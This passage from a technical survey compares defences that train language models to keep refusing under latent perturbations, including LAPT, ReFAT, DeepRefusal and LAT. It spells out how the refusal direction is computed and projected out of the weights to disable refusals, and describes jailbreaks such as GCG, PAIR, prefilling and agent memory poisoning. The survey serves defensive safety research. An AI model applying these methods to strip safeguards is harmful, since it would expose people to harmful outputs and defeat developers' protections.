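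Training is very short. It takes 20 steps on at most 160 examples, with the loss on the original response. Gu and colleagues then average the trained weights $\theta_{\text{trained}}$ with the original ones,

$$\theta=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}},$$

choosing the largest $\lambda$ up to 0.5 that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five percentage points of the original. The attack success rates below are averages over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours, which they located again after training.

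| Model | $\lambda$ | Success under noise before | Success under noise after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 0.2 | 32% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 0.3 | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 29% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 0.2 | 40% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% | 28% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the weakest result and the smallest $\lambda$. It kept only a tenth of the change that training made to its weights, because keeping more would have lowered its accuracy too much. Since there are no results for the models before averaging, it is hard to tell whether training worked less well on this model or averaging undid most of the effect. The loss of ability was modest, with accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems falling from 76% to 75% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 82% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

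These results show that models can learn to withstand the noise they trained on. They are much weaker evidence of general robustness, because the test uses the same kind of noise on cases from the same 100 requests. The experiment also lacks a comparison with fine-tuning on the same refusals without noise. This comparison matters most for the base models, which had no safety training and might have improved just from seeing refusals. Another language model, QwQ-32B, judged the answers. It agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of 100 answers, so a fall of seven points could partly reflect judging errors.

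Gu and colleagues also tested the trained models on two wider sets of harmful requests. On HEx-PHI, the attack success rate fell from 63% to 16% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 420 further requests from AdvBench, the rate for Llama hardly changed, from 45.5% to 44.5%. They do not make clear whether this test included noise. If it did not, the starting rate of 45.5% is puzzling, because they report very low rates for the safety-trained models on AdvBench requests without noise.

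Testing on the training noise also cannot rule out that the model has learned to respond to the noise itself. Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to one of two sentences in a prompt and asked the model which one had been disturbed. All eight models they tried reached around 80% accuracy or more at some noise level, and most reached 100%. Their Olmo model was above chance even before fine-tuning. A model could therefore in principle learn to refuse more firmly when it detects noise and behave as before when it does not. This remains a conjecture, because Fornasiere and colleagues did not train on noise. Including undisturbed harmful requests in training would make noise a less useful cue for refusal, and tests on undisturbed jailbreaks would show whether the model had relied on it.

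### Random and gradient-based perturbations as tests

In the attacks by Gu and colleagues described earlier, random noise broke 41% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals, while a gradient-based perturbation of the same norm broke 82%. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 45% and 74%.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the noise results vary with the random seed. When the noise test was repeated on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three seeds, the rate at the most vulnerable layer was 42%, 56% and 65%. Even with the seed most favourable to noise, the gradient keeps a 17-point advantage on this safety-trained model. On the base model, where noise had done slightly better than the gradient, the rate ranged from 55% to 66%, so that difference may be due to chance.

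If a request counts as broken when the perturbation succeeds at any layer, the difference almost disappears on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 96% for noise and 99% for the gradient. That measure gives noise a separate try at each of 32 layers. The noise is also redrawn before every generated token, and longer answers gave higher success rates. The success rate at a single layer is more informative for a defender because it shows how much direction matters when the number of tries is fixed.

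A smaller experiment tested the curvature argument more directly, using 20 examples with Llama-3.2-3B-Base to compare how the loss changed along the gradient-based direction and along a random one. The loss curved much more sharply along the gradient-based direction, as expected if sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. Whether LAPT reduces that concentration is unknown, because the published tests of the trained models do not include gradient-based perturbations.

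### What noise can guarantee

It would be wrong to conclude that noise cannot protect against an adversary, because certified smoothing, also called randomised smoothing, relies on isotropic noise alone. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $F$ and define a smoothed classifier that returns the class $F$ chooses most often when the input carries Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per entry. Suppose $F$ returns the most common class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. The smoothed answer then cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

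$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose there are two classes. Among all classifiers that return class A with probability $p_A$ under the noise, the one most vulnerable to a shift $\delta$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For that classifier, the shift lowers the probability of A to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than the certified radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If there is a nearby boundary in any direction, enough draws fall on the far side of it to lower $p_A$ and shrink the certified radius, even if no single draw points straight at the boundary.

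The guarantee applies to the vote, not to $F$ itself, so the deployed system has to keep adding noise. On the image dataset ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies of each image to make a prediction and about 100,000 to certify a radius, which took 110 seconds per image. They also trained $F$ on noise of the same $\sigma$, because a classifier trained without noise tends to misclassify noisy images. The best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

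The certified radius is small compared with the norm of the noise. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the largest radius certifiable with 99.9% confidence is about $4\sigma$. In a latent space of 4,096 dimensions, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a norm of about $64\sigma$. Noise as long as the activation, as in LAPT, could therefore certify shifts of at most one-sixteenth of the activation's length. Certifying the budget of 6 common in latent adversarial training would require noise with a norm of at least 96, and the model would have to give the same answer nearly every time despite the noise.

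Applying this to a chat model raises further problems. The developer has to reduce each answer to a class, such as refusal or compliance, and generate many answers for every request. The certificate covers only shifts at the layer where the noise is added, and a rewritten prompt may cause a much larger shift there. Isotropic noise also certifies only a ball, which extends equally far in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants with unequal noise that certify regions longer in some directions than in others, which would suit an uneven latent space better. None of these theorems certifies a model that is trained with noise but runs without it, as LAPT models do.

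### Noise as a detector

Some defences add noise at run time without seeking a certificate. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) assumes that successful jailbreaks are fragile, so that suitable noise in the prompt, the embeddings or an intermediate layer makes them fail. It reports lower attack success than existing defences, including against attackers who adapt to it. Gu and colleagues found that noise can also have the opposite effect, turning refusals into compliance. The two findings are compatible if both kinds of request leave the model close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

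Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, use noise to find malicious entries in the memory of an AI agent, a language model that stores past tasks and retrieves them later. They add weak noise to each stored entry's embedding, measure how well the entry keeps its similarity to the original and its advantage in retrieval, and gradually reduce the weight of entries that look unstable. In one test on an agent that handles health records, they compared several types of noise with the same expected squared norm. The attack success rate was 2.14% with both isotropic and anisotropic Gaussian noise, but accuracy on harmless tasks was 85.0% with isotropic noise and 81.3% with anisotropic.

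Isotropic noise is a natural choice here because the defender does not know which entries are malicious or in which direction they are unstable. It was better at preserving useful memories but did not stop more attacks. Liu and colleagues also never updated the model's weights, so their result does not show that isotropic noise would be the better perturbation to train on.

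## Training against a known direction or subspace

A directional perturbation is useful only if the developer knows a direction that affects the behaviour they want to protect. The refusal direction is easy to compute, and anyone with a model's weights can use it to turn off refusals. Training against it therefore reproduces one real attack almost exactly. How well this training protects against jailbreaks depends on whether they work through the same direction, and on what the model relies on once that direction is removed.

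### Computing and removing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the request in the chat format, where the model is about to start its answer. For each layer and each of these positions they computed

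$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation over a group of requests. This gives many candidate directions. They kept the one that, on held-out requests, best caused refusals when added and best prevented them when removed, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. Removal is a projection:

$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^\top h .$$

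They applied it at every layer and every token position, so that no later layer could write the direction back.

Suppose the latent space has three dimensions, and the mean activation is $(4,7,1)$ on harmful requests and $(1,3,1)$ on harmless ones. The difference $r$ is $(3,4,0)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector $\hat r$ is $(0.6,0.8,0)$. A request about bombs with activation $(3,9,2)$ has a component of $0.6\cdot3+0.8\cdot9=9$ along $\hat r$. Removing this component leaves $(3,9,2)-9\hat r=(-2.4,\,1.8,\,2)$.

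Zero is not necessarily a neutral value for the component. Harmless requests average 3 in this example, and Yu and colleagues found that they lie away from zero in Llama-3-8B too. In their early experiments, zeroing the component noticeably degraded the model, so when they attack a finished model, they set the component to the average for harmless requests. In the example, this gives $(-0.6,\,4.2,\,2)$.

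*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a replication in which removing the direction cut refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. An attacker can get the same effect without intervening while the model runs, by replacing each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W-\hat r\hat r^\top W$. Arditi and colleagues did this to a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5. The edit's success can depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. The edited Llama-2-7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests under the default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

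### Refusal Feature Adversarial Training

Yu and colleagues' Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT) repeats the following steps:

1. Every four training steps, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and compute a new $r$ for each layer from the activations at the last token of the request.
2. Take a batch of harmful requests and, with probability $p=0.5$, subtract each layer's $r$ from their activations. In Llama-3-8B this happens from layer 8 to layer 32.
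3. Compute the loss on the refusal, whether or not the activations were disturbed.
4. Compute the loss on helpful answers to a batch of harmless requests, always without a perturbation.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The full objective is

$$-p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P(y\mid x;\,h-r)\big]-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P(y\mid x;\,h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P(y\mid x;\,h)\big].$$

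The middle term keeps ordinary harmful requests in the training data, so the model doesn't learn to refuse only when the direction is missing. Yu and colleagues tried probabilities from 0.25 to 1 on a small set of requests, and 0.5 gave the best balance between requests with and without an attack.

Subtracting $r$ is a shortcut for setting the component along $\hat r$ to the harmless average. The two agree for the average harmful request, but subtraction preserves the differences between requests. In the example, it turns $(3,9,2)$ into $(0,5,2)$, whose component along $\hat r$ is 4, while the harmless average is 3. A second projection along the same direction has no effect, but the residual stream carries every subtraction forward, so subtracting similar vectors at successive layers can add up to a shift well past the harmless average.

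Because there is no inner search, each weight update takes on average 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT. Training used 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless ones that sound dangerous. One epoch worked best, and further epochs tended to raise attack success.

Yu and colleagues also examined the trained Llama-3-8B's answers with its refusal direction removed. The model still often opened in a friendly tone, as the original model does under this attack, but then refused. Asked about identity theft, the original model began "A sneaky question!" and listed the steps, while the trained model made a similar quip and then declined. Training evidently did not restore the standard opening, and the refusal came from information that remained in the activations.

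### Do jailbreaks remove the same direction?

The case for using ReFAT against jailbreaks is based on Yu and colleagues' finding that successful attacks shift activations against the refusal direction. They tested four attacks, which were GCG, two methods that search for natural-sounding prompts (PAIR and AutoDAN), and a collection of human-written jailbreaks. The shift appeared at all but the earliest layers. It pointed against the refusal direction much more than along a control direction, which they computed by splitting the same pool of prompts at random.

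Arditi and colleagues traced how this can happen for one adversarial suffix on Qwen-1.8B. The suffix lowered the activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. In the eight attention heads (parallel units of an attention block) that contributed most to the refusal direction, the adversarial suffix shifted attention from the harmful instruction to itself, so the heads contributed much less to that direction. This explanation covers only one suffix on one small model, and other jailbreaks may suppress the direction in other ways.

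The shift could still be a side effect, but restoring the component along $\hat r$ to its usual level for harmful requests stopped nearly all the attacks, which is stronger evidence. The restoration probably didn't make the model refuse everything, because with the component held at that level, Llama-3-8B's score on a test of ordinary conversation fell only from 7.24 to 7.07 out of 10. This matters because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it could block a jailbreak that worked in some other way.

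Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, strengthened the causal claim with a random-vector control. They tested FlipAttack, which scrambles the word order of a request and asks the model to reconstruct it, on a Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training. The attack succeeded 82% of the time and reduced the activation along the refusal direction by 96%. Restoring the direction cut the success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

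### Better than 99 random vectors

Yu and colleagues also argue that the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. For each harmful request, they added one vector at a time to the residual stream at all layers, either the refusal direction scaled to unit length or one of 99 random unit vectors. They ranked all 100 by how far each lowered a score meant to measure the model's preference for refusing over complying. Refusal directions computed from the last few layers ranked close to the worst.

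Outranking 99 random vectors is a weak test in 4,096 dimensions, where a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only $1/64$ along the gradient. The best of 99 such vectors reaches about $2.5/64$, or 0.04. A direction with a cosine of 0.05 to the gradient would therefore usually rank first while doing a twentieth of the worst-case damage. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding control, a direction fitted to the difference between two groups of harmless inputs. This direction has the same general geometry as the refusal direction but no connection with harm.

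The printed score divides the log-probability of the refusal by the log-probability of the compliant answer. Both are negative, so the score falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The formula also adds the refusal direction, although an attacker would subtract it. These may be notation errors, but a test that followed the formula exactly would give the direction a better score for causing refusals.

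*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that the difference in means is not the worst fixed direction. It used gradient descent to search for a direction whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests and whose addition makes it refuse harmless ones. The loss also penalises other changes to harmless answers. Removing the resulting direction broke refusals about as well as removing the difference in means, and subtracting a multiple of it worked better on average. An attack optimised separately for each request has more freedom than any fixed direction. ReFAT is best understood as training on one strong perturbation that real attacks resemble, with no guarantee of robustness to stronger ones.

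### One fixed direction, removed at random

DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, differs from ReFAT in how it chooses the direction and where it removes it. The developer selects one direction before training, using the procedure of Arditi and colleagues, and never updates it. For each layer $l$ the method draws $Q_l$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and for each token $t$ in that layer it draws $M_{l,t}$ in the same way. The activation becomes

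$$h_t^{l\,\prime}=h_t^{l}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^\top h_t^{l}.$$

Removal requires both draws to be 1, so it affects a share $p^2$ of the activations. The refusal signal is removed at only some layers and tokens, and the model has to rebuild it there. Some training examples begin the answer with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, after which the model must still refuse. This prepares it for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

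Xie and colleagues varied $p$ on Llama-3-8B. In the table, the original direction comes from the model before training, and the recomputed direction from the trained model. The last column gives refusals of harmless requests that sound risky.

| $p$ | Activations altered | Success when removing original direction | Success when removing recomputed direction | GCG success | Harmless requests refused |
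|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0% | 49.5% |

At $p=0.3$ the model has largely stopped relying on its original refusal direction, but an attacker who computes a new one still succeeds 73.5% of the time. Recomputing the direction stops working only at $p=0.5$. Higher values add little protection, and by $p=1$ the model refuses half of the harmless requests, so some of its apparent robustness is a general tendency to refuse. Xie and colleagues chose $p=0.5$.

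They also compared ways of choosing the direction, and their results conflict with the design of ReFAT, which recomputes the directions during training. In this comparison, removing the recomputed direction succeeded 0.2% of the time after training with one fixed direction, 77.4% with a separate fixed direction for each layer, and 75.8% with directions recomputed as in ReFAT. Yet Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT reduced the success of removal on the same model from 53% to 10%.

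Sampling error is one reason to prefer a fixed direction. When a direction is computed as the difference between two means, each over 32 requests, its random error is about a quarter of the typical distance between a request and its group's mean. This error changes with each new sample, and ReFAT includes no check that the resulting vector still controls refusals. Xie and colleagues found that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed such a check.

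However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of recomputing the directions. Prefilling attacks succeeded 76% of the time against the version with recomputed directions, but only 0.4% of the time against the one with a fixed direction per layer. When training did not include the harmful prefixes, the attacks succeeded 84% of the time. The version with recomputed directions may therefore have lost the benefit of the prefixes for a reason unrelated to the choice of direction.

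Coalson and Hong, working independently, could not reliably reproduce the results of ReFAT, which has no official code. They also tested a Llama-3-8B trained with DeepRefusal. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time when they removed the recomputed difference in means, far more often than Xie and colleagues had found, and 37.5% of the time when they removed a direction found by the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues. Training against a fixed direction thus gives substantial protection, but an attacker who looks for a better direction can still often find one.

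### How many directions refusal uses

If refusal depends on one dominant direction, removing it does great damage, and training has an obvious target. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asks where this concentration comes from. Take a matrix $M$ with one row per harmful request, each row being the request's activation minus the mean harmless activation. Its stable rank is

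$$\operatorname{sr}(M)=\frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values, which measure how far the rows extend along successive perpendicular directions. Singular values of 10, 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.1, and three equal values give 3. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the stable rank was between about 1 and 3 for sets of 60 requests.

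Labunets attributes the low values to how refusals begin. For a refusal whose first token is $r_1$, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the final activation is $Wp-w_{r_1}$, where $w_{r_1}$ is the vector that converts activations into a score for $r_1$, and $Wp$ is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's predictions. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same term $-w_{r_1}$, so training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in much the same direction. The stable rank of the matrix of target tokens is exactly $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 first tokens. Such repetition is common. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, for example, all 300 refusals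 by one model began with "I'm".

To test the explanation, Labunets trained OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Each run stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing the difference in means then prevented fewer refusals. A developer could combine varied openings with ReFAT or DeepRefusal by rewriting the refusals in the training data. But the evidence comes from one small model, and Labunets did not test an attacker who removes several directions at once, which might undo much of the protection.

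Stable rank measures how activations spread, not what causes refusals, so a higher stable rank also does not mean that the model has backup mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for causes and found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations $\sum_i\lambda_i b_i$ of perpendicular vectors $b_i$ with non-negative weights that are not all zero. They also showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent. A later layer may use the component along one direction to compute the component along another, so removing the first also weakens the second.

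Other work finds directions that are far from perpendicular. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) describes refusal as a curved region represented by many closely aligned directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. At a cosine of 0.5, removing one direction from a second vector leaves 87% of the second vector's length. Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Removing the safety direction eliminated most refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30–50% of requests that were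 incomplete or beyond its abilities.

A direction that affects only the style of refusal is a poor choice for training. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction into components. Removing one component at a late layer reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but in more than half of the affected cases the model deflected instead of complying. A developer who counts only phrases such as "I cannot" would overestimate that component's importance.

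### Removing a growing subspace

Coalson and Hong train the model to keep several directions that can each cause refusal. In each of ten rounds, they use the gradient method to find a direction whose removal disables the current model's refusals, add it to the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse with all of them missing. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the directions found so far, the perturbed activation is

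$$h'=h-QQ^\top h .$$

The perturbation is low-rank, with up to ten dimensions, and as in DeepRefusal, it needs no search for each example. On harmless requests, the model runs without the perturbation, and a KL penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original model.

Keeping the old directions in training mattered. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B, Coalson and Hong removed only the newest direction in each training round. When they later removed all ten directions from the resulting model, 97% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 1% for the model trained with the growing subspace. A model trained against only the latest direction can go back to relying on earlier ones. The same could happen in ReFAT, which discards each direction after four steps, although ReFAT recomputes directions frequently and so might catch the model returning to an old one.

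The trained model also responds to jailbreaks as intended. PAIR and AutoDAN reduced its activation along the first two directions by 53–58%, but along the next three by only 25–45%. The last five directions were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, and on Gemma-2-2B attack success stopped falling after about seven rounds. Ten rounds therefore do not produce ten working backups, and they do not cover every direction an attacker might use. On the final Llama-3-8B, an attack that removed one newly optimised direction still succeeded 17% of the time.

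### Prompts unlike those that define the direction

Some GCG attacks still worked on Llama-3-8B after ReFAT, and Yu and colleagues noticed that many of these prompts changed the kind of language the model used. One prompt, a request for code to get past a web application's security filters, ended in a string that included the word "italiano", and the model apologised in Italian before supplying the code. The model answered another, about how to exploit a known flaw in server software, in slangy English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform, and recommend using more varied language.

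They did not test this remedy, and the direction may not be at fault. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that the same direction works across languages. If so, a direction computed in English should also work in Italian, and the gap may come from the refusal training, which was mainly in standard English. Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal on 440 harmful requests translated into each of five languages. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 0.2% in French and from 20% to 0.5% in Tamil, without any training specific to those languages. However, these were plain translations, whereas GCG had searched for strings that defeated the trained model.

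Changes of setting can matter as much as changes of language. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals in conversation with refusals when the model acts through software tools, and computes a separate refusal direction for tool use. Gradually removing a direction common to both settings made refusals fail first in tool use, in every model where both eventually broke down. A developer who computes the direction from chat requests alone may therefore overestimate how well the trained model will refuse when it acts as an agent. A defender against hidden triggers lacks even the triggered prompts needed to compute a direction.

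## Training against optimised latent attacks

Training against optimised latent attacks requires a loss that measures failure, but the developer doesn't need to know a direction in advance. The search can move in any of several thousand directions within the budget, so what the model learns depends heavily on what the loss rewards.

### The algorithm

For a batch of harmful requests, each with a refusal $y$ and a compliant answer $\tilde y$, one round of LAT goes as follows:

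1. Run the requests through the lower part of the model to get the activations $f(x)$, and set $\delta$ to zero or to a small random value.
2. Move $\delta$ one step down the gradient of the attack loss: $\delta\leftarrow\delta-\eta\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$.
3. If $\delta$ is now longer than the budget, shrink it back: $\delta\leftarrow\delta\cdot\min(1,\epsilon/\|\delta\|)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 8 to 16 times.
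5. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights to lower the defence loss with $\delta$ in place, plus a loss on harmless requests without any perturbation.
6. Discard $\delta$ and take the next batch.

Steps 2 and 3 together are projected gradient descent. For example, if the budget is 6 and a step moves the perturbation to $(6,8)$, which has length 10, the projection scales it down to $(3.6,4.8)$.

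*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses 16 attack steps with a learning rate of 0.001, followed by four weight updates against the same attack. Reusing the attack means that four updates take 20 forward and backward passes, rather than the 68 needed to compute a fresh attack for each update. However, from the second update on, the model trains against an attack optimised against its earlier weights.

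With steps this small, the attack may never reach the budget. If it starts from zero and uses plain gradient descent, 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 cover a distance of 6 only if the gradient's average length is at least 375. Adam, a common optimiser, changes each entry by roughly the learning rate per step, so a vector with 4,096 entries moves a distance of about 1 at most. Two developers who both report a budget of 6 may therefore be training on perturbations of very different sizes.

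### What the target adds

Sheshadri and colleagues give the attacker two goals in their jailbreak experiments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(\tilde y\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(y\mid x,\delta)\big).$$

Lowering the first term makes the compliant answer more likely, and lowering the second makes the refusal less likely. The defence loss is the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde y$ exchanged. An untargeted attack is optimised only to make the refusal less likely.

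The form $\log(1-P)$ avoids the flat region that weakens an ordinary untargeted attack. If the model gives the first token of its refusal a probability of 0.999, the gradient with respect to that token's score is only 0.001 in size for an attack that raises the cross-entropy $-\log P$, but 0.999 for one that lowers $-\log(1-P)$. The same form gives the defence a stopping point, because $-\log(1-P(\tilde y))$ approaches zero once the compliant answer is very unlikely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* instead subtracts the cross-entropy on $\tilde y$. That loss has no lower limit, so the optimiser can keep reducing it by making an already improbable answer even less probable.

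Many perturbations within the budget stop a refusal without producing anything harmful, for instance by making the model change the subject or repeat itself. An untargeted attack follows the steepest route away from refusal, whether or not the output is harmful, and the model learns to recover from that. A targeted attack has to make one particular compliant answer more likely, so producing gibberish doesn't help it. The perturbations it finds probably act on the same internal features that the model uses when it complies. The budget is still an unrestricted ball, but the developer gives the search information about the threat through the loss instead of through a chosen direction.

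That information can also make the attacks too similar. If most of the compliant answers begin with "Sure", the attacks on different requests will share a component, by the same argument that Labunets makes about refusals with a common first word.

### Layers, tokens and stability

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt because its tokens are the same for the attacker's loss and the defence loss. The attacker's loss is computed over the tokens of the compliant answer $\tilde y$ and the defence loss over those of the refusal $y$, so a perturbation computed for the fifth token of $\tilde y$ would have no sensible counterpart in $y$. In their jailbreak experiments, they attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 and optimised the four perturbations jointly, so the perturbation at layer 8 could make the one at layer 16 more effective.

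*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* compares attacks on single layers in Qwen3-8B. Training worked best with attacks at layers 8 to 16, and much less well with attacks on the embeddings or the last layers. Attacking several layers at once needed fewer training steps than attacking any single layer. Raising the perturbation budget above 1 brought little further benefit, which the paper takes as a sign that the exact value matters little. However, the same plateau would appear if the attack steps were too short for the perturbation to grow any larger.

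LAT can be difficult to run. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended on the dataset, the layers and the budget, and they had to handle undefined numerical values during training. Alternating LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations helped keep training stable. When they tried to combine LAT with R2D2, which trains on GCG strings, training became unstable, and they left the combination for later work.

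### The 2024 jailbreak experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had one model write harmful requests, grouped these by similarity and kept one request from each group. A second model, with little safety training, wrote the compliant answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals.

Their baseline was refusal training without perturbations, which makes refusals more likely and compliant answers less likely. The full method added optimised attacks on both the token embeddings and the hidden layers. They evaluated both with six attacks: direct requests, PAIR, prefilling, GCG, AutoPrompt (an older gradient-guided search for token strings), and many-shot jailbreaking (filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying) combined with GCG. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

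| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone stopped most of the attacks that search for token strings, but PAIR, which rewrites the request in natural language, succeeded slightly more often than before. Adding the perturbations reduced every attack success rate that was still above zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

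We can't tell from these figures how much the hidden-layer attacks contributed, because the Llama-3 experiment has no version with embedding attacks alone. The Llama-2 experiment has one, in which training against embedding attacks reduced the success rate of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0%, prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3% and GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding hidden-layer attacks could therefore lower these rates by only a few more percentage points.

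The saving in computation is much clearer. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, while the method with LAT needed nine times as many. That is a saving of more than 700-fold in passes, but about 36-fold in GPU hours, because the number of passes does not account for how many can run in parallel. On Llama-2, the LAT model still did at least as well as the R2D2 model on all but one measure.

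The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader, the model that decides whether an answer is harmful. PAIR succeeded against the original Llama-3 8.9% of the time under the main grader and 54.0% under a second one, though the methods ranked similarly under both. Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks by hand, and found that a student's question about the history of Molotov cocktails that ended by asking how to make one could still get harmful answers from the trained Llama-3.

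The training probably caused more needless refusals than first appeared. The trained Llama-3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. But when *MixAT* later tested the published model on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model answered only 63.6% of them, compared with 98.0% for the original Llama-3.

In an appendix, Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 experiment with untargeted attacks. The resulting model lost less general ability than the one trained with targeted attacks. It was about as robust, or slightly less so, against most of the jailbreaks, but much less robust against prefilling and GCG. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a particular compliant answer, and GCG searches for a string that makes such an answer likely. Targeted latent attacks also push the model towards a particular compliant answer,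 which may be why training against them helps most against these two jailbreaks.

### Perturbing embeddings and rewording prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding-space method, also called continuous adversarial training (CAT), applies the same algorithm at the model's input. The perturbed embeddings seldom correspond to real words, but the perturbation passes through every layer, as a jailbreak does. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result by Fu and colleagues for attacks made of real tokens, in which training on adversarial suffixes of a given length protected models against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. Training attacks may therefore not need to be as long as those expected in use.

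Because a reworded request can fall outside the ball around the original, *MixAT* places the ball around reworded requests:

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\},$$

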